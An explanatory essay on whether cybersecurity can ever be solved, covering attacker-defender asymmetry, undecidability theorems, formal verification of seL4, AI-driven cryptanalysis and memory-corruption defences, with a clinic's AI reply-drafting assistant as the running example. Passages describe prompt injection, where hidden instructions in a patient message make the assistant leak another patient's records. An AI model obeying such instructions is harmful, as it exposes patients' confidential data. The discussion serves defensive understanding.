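# Can cybersecurity ever be fully solved? Attackers, defenders and the regulation of AI security

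## What would it mean for cybersecurity to be solved?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computer systems, and the information they hold, from people who try to misuse them. Specialists disagree about whether this work can ever be finished. Many expect attackers to always find a way around new protections. Others have argued since 2026 that software contains a limited number of flaws, and that AI can help defenders find them all. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "finished" means.

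In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024), the three classic aims of security are that an attacker should not be able to read what is off limits (confidentiality), change what is off limits (integrity), or disrupt the service for everyone else (availability). The US federal standard, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*, includes personal privacy under confidentiality.

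The example used from here on is a clinic whose patients send it messages through a web portal. An AI assistant reads each message, looks up the patient's record and drafts a reply, which a clinician then sends, edits or throws away. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, reviewed 23 studies of AI-drafted replies and reported that several large US health systems had begun to use them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reported that clinicians in live pilots had to edit nearly all the drafts before sending them. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarised a study of one such tool after clinicians had adopted it.

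For this clinic, confidentiality fails if one patient's test results appear in a reply to another patient. Integrity fails if an outsider alters a dose in the record. Availability fails if the portal is down when people need their prescriptions renewed.

### Flaws, attacks and protections

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone could use to break its security. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary lists more than a dozen versions of this definition, and many cover weak procedures and internal controls as well as bad code. A clinic that never cancels the passwords of former staff has a vulnerability even if its software is perfect.

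An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, a review by Google's threat intelligence group, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) define a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. They counted 90 in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen over the previous four years, though they could count only those that somebody detected. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and patched, but it stays open on every machine where nobody has installed the patch. Charrier and colleagues find that the time between the disclosure of n-days and their widespread use by attackers is shrinking, which increases the risk for organizations that patch infrequently, such as a clinic that updates its software twice a year.

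A mitigation makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. For example, the Firefox browser runs each website in a sandbox, a sealed-off process with few privileges, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the code that draws web pages needs a second flaw to get out. In *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla describes several overlapping layers of this kind and concedes that none is bulletproof. Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. NIST's *defense-in-depth* entry includes people and operations among the barriers, as well as technology, so by that definition the clinician who reads each draft is one of the clinic's layers.

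Before choosing layers, a defender needs a threat model, which is a statement of what to protect, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. The clinic might set out to protect patients' records from an outsider who can send messages through the portal but has no staff password. This model leaves out dishonest employees, but the clinic at least knows that it does. Gaps that nobody thought of are worse. Böhme gives the example of a picture-cropping tool that Google shipped with Android in 2018. Five years later, researchers found that the tool only marked the unwanted part of the image as cropped and left the data in the file, so people who had cropped a card number out of a photograph might have shared the number anyway. In hindsight, the tool obviously needed a requirement to delete the cropped data.

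### Four meanings of "solved"

People who say that security can or cannot be solved may have any of these in mind:

1. No attack of any kind can succeed.
2. One attack class, meaning a family of attacks that share an underlying cause, no longer works.
3. Defenders have found and fixed every flaw in one product.
4. Attacks cost more than they yield, so losses stay tolerable even though an occasional attack gets through.

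The strictest standard by far is that no attack can succeed. To meet it, the clinic would have to withstand a bribed receptionist and a defective processor as well as every attack through the portal. Theoretical results also suggest this standard would be hard to meet, starting with Cohen's proof that no general virus detector can exist.

Eliminating one class of attack is a far more modest goal, and engineers know how to do it in some cases. In memory corruption, for example, an attacker makes a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should leave alone. Such flaws made up roughly 35 per cent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues tracked in 2025, and programming languages such as Rust prevent most of them. But even if the clinic's supplier rewrote the whole portal in Rust and memory corruption disappeared, a patient's message could still carry a prompt injection,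 meaning hidden instructions that the assistant obeys as if they came from the clinic. The assistant might then copy someone else's results into its draft without any memory error occurring.

Now suppose the supplier goes further and removes every flaw in the portal, much as Mozilla now thinks defenders can do for a browser. The clinic may still be insecure. It may be running last year's version, or it may have given every temporary receptionist the right to open every record, in which case the records leak even though the software does exactly what its designers intended.

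The economic meaning differs from the others because it allows for flaws. Mozilla says that browser makers long regarded zero exploits as unrealistic and tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Exploit prices are a rough measure of how well this works. Böhme cites brokers offering 2.5 to 3 million dollars for a complete set of exploits against a modern phone. *The Defender's Dilemma*, from the American research institute RAND, also uses cost as its measure and models how an organisation's choices affect what it spends on confronting cyberattacks. By the economic standard, our clinic could have dozens of unpatched flaws and still count as secure if breaking in cost more than the records would sell for.

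This kind of security is fragile. Böhme points out that a system nobody has a reason to attack only appears secure, and only until someone finds a reason. This view of security also leaves open whose losses are tolerable. An attack that barely pays can still do serious harm. For example, a thief may make very little from a stolen psychiatric record, but the patient may lose a job because of it.

### The argument for an endless race

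The case for thinking that defenders will never finish usually rests on four premises, though its proponents seldom set them out together:

1. An attacker needs one flaw, while a defender must close all of them.
2. Systems keep changing, and changes bring new flaws.
3. Attackers observe defences and adapt to them.
4. No test shows that no flaw remains.

The first is widely accepted. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation by the US National Academies, treats it as the basic asymmetry of the field and adds that it has historically favoured attackers, especially where systems are complex and changeable.

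Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the attacker's advantage with a calculation. In a version of his example with corrected figures, a large product has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester needs on average 1,000,000,000 hours to find any particular one. A lone attacker with 1,000 spare hours a year finds one bug a year (1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). A defender with 10,000,000 hours, ten thousand times as many, finds 10,000 bugs. That is 1 per cent of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug after a year is one in a hundred. Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs found and a 10 per cent chance, which seems to be a slip, since finding that many would take ten times the testing hours stated. The corrected figures strengthen his point.

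Anderson also considered what might help the defender. It would make little difference if only 1 per cent of bugs mattered for security, because the attacker could compensate with a hundred helpers. More promisingly, a single fix such as a better compiler might remove a whole family of bugs, or designers might make the security-critical part of a system small enough to search completely. Anderson doubted that the market would reward the small design, because it makes work harder for the developers a platform wants to attract. His calculation also depends on bugs being so plentiful that different testers rarely find the same ones.

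Systems change after they are tested. Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reported in October that Epic, a supplier of health record software, now lets its AI agents fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. If a clinic tested its system in September and then switched this feature on, its test results would describe a system it no longer has. Attackers also adapt. Charrier and colleagues describe spyware vendors extending their chains of exploits to get past newer protections on phones. Testing can also miss flaws that are already there. Böhme gives the example of Suricata, a program that watches networks for intrusions. A person carefully auditing its code by hand found a flaw in a single line that had been missed by years of fuzzing, which means bombarding a program with automatically generated inputs.

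If all four premises were true, they would be hard to reconcile with a system that no attack can ever break. They are weaker evidence against the other meanings of "solved". If attackers give up on memory corruption and turn to stolen passwords, they have adapted, but memory corruption attacks have still ended. A product may be free of flaws even if no test can show this conclusively. Attackers may also lose money even if they need only one flaw and never stop adapting.

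The following sections check the premises about change, adaptation and testing against mathematics and the historical record. This section answers the premise that one flaw is enough by looking at what an intruder has to do after finding one.

### After the first flaw

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, drawing on the company's experience of intrusions between 2004 and 2010. The intruder researches the target, prepares a weapon, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs a foothold, opens a channel back to the outside, and only then goes after the data. The flaw described in premise 1 gets the intruder through the fourth stage. Failure at any other stage also ends the attempt, and the paper concludes that, contrary to conventional wisdom, such attackers have "no inherent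 advantage over defenders."

Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, makes a similar point about detection. A defender has to be right everywhere to keep an intruder out, but needs to notice only one sign of the intruder's presence to start responding. An intruder who spreads to more machines leaves more signs. The asymmetry can therefore reverse once the intruder gets in, because the intruder then has to avoid mistakes.

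Suppose, for illustration, that the defender has a 30 per cent chance of noticing the intruder at each of the five stages from delivery onwards, and that these chances are independent. The intruder then has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of getting through all five unseen, compared with 70 per cent for a single stage. If the layers share a blind spot, the chances are no longer independent and much of this benefit disappears.

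Persistence favours the attacker. At the same odds, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 97 per cent chance of completing at least one unseen. Hutchins and colleagues reply that attempts are not really independent, because attackers reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, and each attempt teaches the defender what to look for. In their illustration, an attacker returns in March with the same zero-day as in December but with new packaging, and slips past some of the old detectors. By June the defenders have used what they learned to add protections at nearly every stage. This works, they say, if defenders improve faster than attackers change. Their answer to the first premise therefore depends on the third, about adaptation, being resolved in the defenders' favour.

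*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) provides a little experimental evidence. It pitted attacking and defending AI agents against each other and found that the two sides did about equally well when a successful defence also had to meet practical constraints, such as keeping the service available. Attacks with several stages did not reliably finish within the 15-minute limit. But the intruders that Hutchins and colleagues had in mind run campaigns lasting years, so the time limit probably made the defence look stronger than it would be against them.

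As Bejtlich says, everything also depends on somebody watching, and security teams often don't control the machines they would need to monitor. Charrier and colleagues find that most routers and similar devices at the edge of a network, which spies favour, cannot run the usual detection software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, a 2025 paper on organisations with weaker security, argues that defenders have a real advantage in choosing and controlling the environment where attacks take place, and that with enough investment they can observe all of it. It also warns against treating every company with a security team as if it were Google. A small clinic, for example, may have one part-time contractor and nobody reading the logs at night.

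The AI assistant makes the clinic's position worse in one respect. It already has access to the records, and its ordinary job is to put information from them into messages sent outside the clinic. An attacker who gets it to obey a hidden instruction may not need to break into the network or set up a separate way to send data out, which removes most of the stages at which a defender might have noticed the attack. The remaining safeguards are the clinician who reads the draft and any limits the clinic has set on which records the assistant can open.

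## Can a system be proved secure?

A proof can cover every input to a program, whereas testing tries only some of them, so a proof could rule out flaws that no amount of testing would find. That would answer the premise that nobody can show a system to be free of flaws. Several theorems limit what such proofs can do, but they fall well short of showing that security is impossible, although people sometimes read them that way.

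### A program that does the opposite

The best-known theorem of this kind concerns computer viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects others by altering them so that they contain a copy of it, perhaps a modified one. A perfect detector would examine any program at all and always report correctly whether it is a virus. Cohen's proof that no such detector can exist runs as follows:

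1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, D.
2. An attacker writes a program, C, which contains D and starts by running D on C's own code.
3. If D reports a virus, C stops without infecting anything. C is then not a virus, so D was wrong.
4. If D reports that C is harmless, C infects another program. C is then a virus, so D was wrong.
5. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the supposition that it is perfect.

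Alan Turing had used the same trick in 1936 to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever.

Watching what a program does instead of reading its code doesn't help. Cohen points out that a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, meets his definition of a virus whenever it builds a new version of itself, even though this is legitimate work. Whether a run is harmful depends on the input, so a monitor would have to judge inputs perfectly, which leads to the same contradiction.

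Real virus scanners don't need to be perfect to be useful. Cohen notes that for any particular virus somebody can build a detector, and for any particular detector somebody can build a virus that evades it. His sample virus marks each infected file with a number on its first line. A scanner can look for that number, but the attacker can then change a digit. Cohen expected the two sides to evolve against each other, with an unclear outcome in all but the simplest cases. We know from his theorem that no scanner will ever be final, but we can't tell from it which side will do better.

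Cohen also found that a virus cannot spread between machines that share nothing, or infect a system that allows no changes to its programs. A screen in the clinic's corridor that can only display the waiting list is immune to viruses in this way. He thought few people would accept such restrictions on a general-purpose computer, because they would lose the benefit of other people's work.

### Rice's theorem and access rights

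In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result. If a property concerns what a program computes rather than how its text is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

Suppose somebody sells the clinic a checker that always determines correctly whether a program would ever reveal a record to the wrong patient. For any program Q, we can build a new program that first runs Q in isolation and then, if Q finishes, reveals a record to the wrong patient. The new program leaks a record if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

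Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman found in 1976 that even managing access rights runs into this difficulty. They represented the rights as a table with a row for each user, a column for each file, and that user's rights over that file in each cell. Rules change the table. For example, a file's owner may give anyone the right to read it, and some rules create new users or files. They asked whether a particular right could ever appear in a cell where it doesn't belong.

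No algorithm can answer this question for every possible set of rules. Because the table can grow without limit, it can serve as the memory of an arbitrary computer, with the rules as its program. The rules can be written so that the right leaks exactly when that computer halts. An algorithm that could always determine whether the right leaks would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

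### What the theorems leave open

All three results rule out a single method that works for every program or every set of rules, but they still allow proofs about a particular program or set of rules.

Suppose the clinic has 12 staff and 5,000 records, which makes 60,000 pairs of person and record, and its rules can only add permission to read. The clinic can apply the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new, which happens after at most 60,000 additions, and then check whether the receptionist can read the psychiatric notes. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also proved that the question can be answered for any system in which each rule makes only one elementary change.

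There are other ways around the theorems. A checker may stop without an answer on hard cases or reject some harmless programs, as compilers for memory-safe languages do. Programmers may also write a program and its proof together, choosing a design that makes the proof manageable. Checking every state of a real computer is possible in theory because its memory is finite, but it is impractical because even a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

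There is good evidence that proofs about particular programs make them more reliable. Xuejun Yang and colleagues spent years testing C compilers with randomly generated programs, and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that it translates programs faithfully. In about six years of processor time, they found no mistranslations in the proved part of CompCert, though they did find errors outside it.

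The theorems therefore matter most when the adversary writes the program. A virus scanner has to deal with whatever attackers send it, so Cohen's argument applies directly. The clinic's supplier is in a better position because it can write the portal so that its properties are easy to prove.

### Why observation cannot settle it

Without a proof, a defender has only experience to go on. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that observation can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure.

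Suppose an adviser tells the clinic that it will be insecure unless staff change their passwords every month. To refute this, the clinic would need to show that some organisation is secure without monthly changes. Ten years without a known break-in wouldn't show that, since perhaps nobody tried to break in, or nobody noticed when someone did. No evidence could therefore refute the adviser's claim. If the adviser had claimed that monthly changes were sufficient for security, a single break-in at an organisation that made them would have refuted it.

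Herley concludes from this that security advice only accumulates, because a new attack, or even an imagined one, can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one. This kind of reasoning also gives defenders no way to rank the measures by importance, which becomes a practical problem when a law makes them mandatory.

His argument is strong against claims about absolute security but weaker against claims about losses. A study could compare the number of break-ins at a few hundred clinics that require monthly changes with the number at a few hundred that don't. It would have problems, including undetected break-ins, but it could still show that the adviser's claim is wrong. People who take "solved" to mean that losses stay tolerable can therefore learn from experience in a way that people who demand invulnerability cannot.

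A security proof doesn't rely on observation, but Herley and Paul van Oorschot argue in a later paper, which Böhme quotes at length, that it concerns a mathematical model. They say people often make the mistake of describing the result as a property of the real machine. The history of one small operating system shows what can go wrong.

### The seL4 kernel and Spectre

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a flaw in it can undo every protection built on top. The developers of a kernel called seL4 aimed to rule out such flaws by formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a written specification. They specified in logic what the kernel may do, then proved that the code does only what the specification allows. A separate program checked each step of the proof.

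The kernel has about 8,700 lines of code, and Böhme puts the proof at 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each line of code. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues added a proof about information flow, showing that if the policy keeps two compartments separate, a program in one can neither learn nor alter what the other holds. A clinic could use a kernel like this to run its public portal and its records on the same machine, with a proof that the portal can reach the records only through approved channels.

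Researchers discovered Spectre, a weakness in the design of most modern processors. When a program has to check a condition, such as whether a user may read a record, the processor predicts the likely result and continues before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the work, but traces remain in the cache, a small memory that makes recently used data faster to fetch again. By measuring tiny differences in how long data takes to fetch, another program can infer what the discarded work accessed, including secrets.

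On affected hardware, Spectre broke the confidentiality that seL4's proof was supposed to guarantee. Every step of the proof was correct, but it showed only that the information cannot flow in a model of the machine that leaves out timing. The real processor leaked the information through a timing channel.

Böhme says we now know that seL4 also needs a constant-time property, meaning that secret data must not affect how long operations take. This property is hard to specify. A rule against speculative execution at branches that depend on secrets would deal with Spectre, but Meltdown, a related flaw, calls for a rule about how secrets affect the cache. These rules cover only some of the shortcuts that processors take, and future processors may have new ones.

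Still, the proof rules out ordinary programming mistakes in the proved code as a way to break the kernel's separation. An attacker has to find something outside the model, such as a quirk of the hardware. Nobody can list all the options that remain, but attackers have far fewer than they would against an unproved kernel.

### Böhme's nine challenges

Spectre is one of the examples Böhme uses to build a general theory of why security guarantees fail. He identifies nine challenges and groups them by whether they concern the properties a defender wants, the reasoning meant to establish those properties, or the people and institutions around the system. The table illustrates his headings using the clinic.

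| Group | Challenge | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Properties | Unknown unknowns | Nobody thought to require that deleted attachments also disappear from the server. |
| Properties | Operationalization | "Keep records private" becomes a list of forbidden actions, and an attacker finds one that is missing from the list. |
| Reasoning | Assumptions | The proof takes for granted that the processor works as its manual describes. |
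| Reasoning | Abstractions | The model of the machine has no clock. |
| Reasoning | Non-universal claims | The supplier tested a million messages, and the attacker sends a different one. |
| Reasoning | Fundamental limits | No checker can decide for every program whether it leaks. |
| Sociotechnical | Infinite regress of trust | The clinic trusts the portal, which depends on a compiler, which somebody built with an older compiler. |
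| Sociotechnical | Competing points of view | Doctors want emergency access to every record, which some patients regard as a hole. |
| Sociotechnical | Security as a function of incentive | Nobody attacks the clinic until a politician becomes a patient. |

Cohen describes a compiler that somebody designed to exploit the regress of trust. When it compiled the program that checks passwords at login, it added a secret entrance. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code that makes both of these changes. Someone could read the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong.

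Böhme concludes that we must assume exploitable flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system. He bases this on cases in which attackers broke into systems despite credible assurances of security. The cases show that these failures happen, but they can't show that every large system has a flaw, or that an attacker could find it without spending too much time or money. "Must assume" is therefore better read as prudent advice than as a theorem.

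Böhme's remedy, which he calls vulnerability-guided hardening, borrows from the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who held that science and mathematics improve through counterexamples. Defenders look for an attack that succeeds despite their method of protection. They then repair both the system and the method, so that the method would catch the same failure elsewhere, and start looking again. With seL4, this would mean changing the kernel and adding timing to the model behind the proof. Böhme compares defences to a fishing net, which is worth mending even though some fish will always slip through.

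Under this approach, each round of the race can leave defenders permanently better off. It also keeps adding requirements, as Herley would predict, although each one at least responds to a demonstrated attack. Whether the rounds become rarer depends on how often engineers introduce features that nobody has modelled, and we can't infer that from Böhme's theory.

### Cryptography as the best case for defenders

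Mathematics favors defenders more in cryptography than almost anywhere else in security. When a patient opens the clinic's portal, the browser and the server agree on a secret key and use it to scramble everything they exchange. With a well-designed cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key but adds almost no work for the defender. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take roughly ten trillion years. The attacker's usual advantages, persistence and freedom to choose the target, help very little with a search that long.

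This security is conditional, however. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Many cryptographic proofs show that anyone who can break a scheme can also solve a problem believed to be hard, but nobody has proved that the problem is hard. Proving that factoring is hard would settle the famous question of whether P equals NP, but factoring might be easy even if P and NP differ. One cipher, the one-time pad, needs no such assumption, but the two sides must share a random key as long as the message in advance and never reuse it.

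Cryptographers rely on years of failed attacks in place of a proof. AI is changing how much assurance that record gives. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was competing to become a US standard. HAWK was meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. An earlier proof had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its mathematical structure would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find such a symmetry. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found one. The work took about 60 hours, cost roughly $100,000 in computing, and needed only occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in the field.

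The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but users would need to double the key size to restore the promised security, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. HAWK's designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a blog post from the security company Entrust, sees the episode as good news because the review worked. That seems fair for a candidate that nobody had deployed. The same model also improved an attack on AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, but only on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, and the attack is far from practical even there.

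### Which keys are at risk

In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 862 bits, and sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude's help. Weis's result came from better engineering of a known method. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one such processor running for 30 years.

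The minimum recommended RSA key today has 2,048 bits. The mathematician John D. Cook's blog post *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times the effort of RSA-260. Multiplying Weis's 30 GPU-years by a similar factor gives hundreds of billions of GPU-years. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had made it easier to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with them, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure. A clinic with a forgotten 1,024-bit key in an old device should replace it.

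Other findings concern the mathematical assumptions themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on problems about structured lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the smallest versions of the standards, so it is not a practical threat. The attack does show that the standards' quantum security would grow much more slowly than people believed if designers scaled them up in a certain way. CIRG also mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are that researchers had trusted for decades, and that this has led to slightly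 faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices.

Some cryptography now in use has turned out to be weaker than people thought. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The weaknesses had always existed, and they do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

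Neither statement names the affected algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web's traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. He thinks RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects other hints, including a second-hand report that someone has broken P-256, one of these curves. He stresses that little is public and that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people, often applying it to an algorithm when any attack beats its promised level of security, however much computation the attack still takes. So 2,048-bit RSA is safe from the factorings of 2026, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the undisclosed work weakens it.

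This makes cryptography a weaker example for the defenders' side than it was a year ago. If an assumption fails, every system that depends on it becomes weaker at once, however carefully its engineers wrote the code. Defenders can switch to another scheme, but that doesn't protect messages an eavesdropper has already recorded, and a patient's diagnosis may still be sensitive in thirty years. CIRG recommends combining two schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker would have to break both, and building systems so that engineers can quickly replace either one. Even so, I hesitate to treat these failures as a victory for attackers.

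 The replacement standards have held so far, and a defender who switches in time regains the enormous advantage in cost.

### If proofs become cheap

Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much work. Few companies would write 23 lines of proof for every line of code, and then revise the proof whenever the code changes. AI could make this more practical. Models now do mathematics at research level, and a proof checker rejects an invalid step whoever or whatever wrote it. Even a model that often makes mistakes can therefore be useful for writing proofs, since a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

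If a proof about the clinic's portal cost a few dollars, the supplier could repeat it after every update. This would largely address the premise that changes bring new flaws. If an update gave the AI assistant access to another company's application, the old proof might no longer hold, and the engineers would learn this before any patient was harmed.

Somebody would still have to choose what to prove. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) argues that, in AI-written cryptography research, machine-checked proofs can help people verify subtle results but are still highly sensitive to how the theorem is stated. Anthropic had a related problem with checking results. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to confirm the AES attack, which the model had found in a week.

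The obvious property for the clinic to prove is that its assistant never reveals one patient's information to another. A proof checker can't work with this until somebody defines "reveals" and "information". A more precise version is that, while drafting a reply, the assistant can open only the record of the patient who sent the message. Engineers could prove this about the ordinary software that controls access to the records, so it would hold even if a hidden instruction took over the assistant.

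But confidentiality could fail even if the proof holds. For example, one patient's record may contain a note about her brother's illness, or a parent with access to a teenager's account may read a reply about contraception. Proving a badly chosen property can also be worthless, since a portal that never sends messages satisfies every rule about what its messages may contain.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted that program verification would fail because nobody would read and discuss proofs about programs as mathematicians do with their theorems. Proof checkers have largely resolved this problem for the steps of a proof, but not for specifications, which people still need to read and argue about.

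How much difficulty remains therefore depends on the software. For a compression program, the central requirement fits on one line: decompressing a compressed file must give back the original. A cryptographic library has to match a published standard. If proofs became easy to produce, they could remove most of the work here, although timing and hardware would still need attention. The clinic's assistant is much harder to specify because its job involves judgements about families, emergencies and consent. AI could help by finding awkward cases that a draft specification allows, which would mean doing Böhme's search for counterexamples before an attacker does. The clinic would still have to decide whether a mother should see the reply to her fifteen-year-old.

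## How have attackers responded to new protections?

Very little software in daily use comes with a proof that it is secure. Most of it relies on mitigations, so the claim that attackers always adapt is largely about how well mitigations have worked. Memory corruption has the longest record. In 1988 the Morris worm used a flaw of this kind, among other methods, to spread through several thousand computers on the early internet. Attackers have kept exploiting such flaws since then, and defenders have kept trying to stop them.

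### What goes wrong in memory

Suppose the clinic's supplier wrote part of the portal in C, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand. The program sets aside space for 20 characters for a patient's surname but doesn't check the length. If somebody sends 200 characters, the program writes the other 180 over whatever comes next in memory. That may include a return address, which records where the program should continue after processing the surname. An attacker who chooses the 200 characters carefully can replace this address and control what the program does next.

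In another common flaw, a program releases memory it has finished using but keeps a pointer, which stores the memory's location. Another part of the program then puts different data there, so the old pointer leads to the wrong data.

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK* (2013), a survey of three decades of this contest, divide an attack into six steps. In the surname example they are:

1. A flaw lets a pointer run past the 20 characters.
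2. The program writes through that pointer.
3. The write changes something that matters, here the return address.
4. The attacker fills in the location of some useful code, which means knowing where that code is.
5. The program loads the altered address and jumps to it.
6. The code at that address runs.

Some attacks take fewer steps. An attacker who only wants to read secrets can stop at step 3, and one who alters ordinary data doesn't need to divert the program.

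### From canaries to data-only attacks

Stack canaries came into use in 1998. The compiler puts a secret random number between the program's data and the return address, and the program checks the number before using that address. The long surname also overwrites the number, so the program detects the change and stops. The check usually slows the program by less than 1 per cent. Attackers responded by using flaws that let them write at a chosen position, which leaves the canary untouched. They also targeted other stored addresses that canaries don't guard, or found ways to read the secret number first.

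In the early attacks, the overlong input contained the attacker's own code, and the program jumped to it. Non-executable memory stopped this. The processor treats each region of memory as either writable or runnable, never both, so code that arrives as input cannot run. This adds almost no overhead because the hardware does it. Browsers are an awkward exception because they turn scripts from websites into runnable code as they go.

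Attackers then stopped injecting their own code and reused code already in the program. A large program contains many short runs of instructions that an attacker can chain together to do something the programmer never intended. Szekeres and colleagues point out that no rule can forbid a program from running its own legitimate code. A researcher known as Solar Designer published the simplest version of this attack in 1997, seven years before Microsoft gave Windows XP the defence it defeats, non-executable memory.

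An attacker has to know where code is in memory to reuse it, so defenders began to load programs at random addresses, different each time. 32-bit computers had too few possible addresses for this to work well. Hovav Shacham and colleagues showed in 2004 that they could find the right address on a web server by guessing, in 216 seconds on average. Guessing is impractical on 64-bit machines if everything is loaded at a random address, but most Linux distributions left the main program at a fixed one, because randomising it slowed 32-bit machines by about 10 per cent.

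Attackers used information leaks to find memory addresses instead of guessing them. An attacker who can exploit a flaw to write to memory can often use it to read memory too, for example by changing the recorded length of a piece of text so that the program also returns whatever follows it. If that includes an address, the attacker can work out where everything else is. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, against software including Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer, that got past both non-executable memory and random addresses this way. In five of them, a script running on the victim's machine read the leaked data and used it to finish building the attack.

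Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, checks each jump against a list of places where the program could legitimately go. The list is drawn up in advance and tends to be permissive. If fifty parts of a program call the same function, it is allowed to return to any of them. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2015 that an attacker could sometimes do serious damage using only permitted jumps.

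Data-only attacks avoid these checks. A program may store a value that records whether the current user is an administrator. An attacker who changes it from no to yes gets an administrator's powers, and every jump the program makes afterwards is correct. In the clinic's portal, changing the stored patient number could bring up another patient's record. Shuo Chen and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on real server programs in 2005, the same year Abadi's group published its defence.

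Attackers often adapted to new protections by switching to techniques that were already known. They had no reason to use these harder methods while easier ones still worked.

### Why the cause survived

All of these defences act late in the attack. They don't add the missing length check, so an attacker can look for another way to exploit the same flaw. Szekeres and colleagues found only one approach without this gap, full memory safety. The program checks each pointer every time it uses it, to make sure that the pointer stays within its own data and that the data still exists. By 2013 researchers could add these checks to existing C programs automatically and had formally proved that the method worked.

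The table gives the slowdowns that Szekeres and colleagues collected. They come from different tests and are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Step it interrupts | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | Widely used by 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | 5, for return addresses only | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | 6 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Random addresses, main program fixed | 4 | 0% | 0% | Yes |
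| Random addresses, whole program (32-bit) | 4 | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, with extra protection for return addresses | 5 | 21% | 56% | No |
| Full memory safety | 1 and 2 | 116% | 300% | No |

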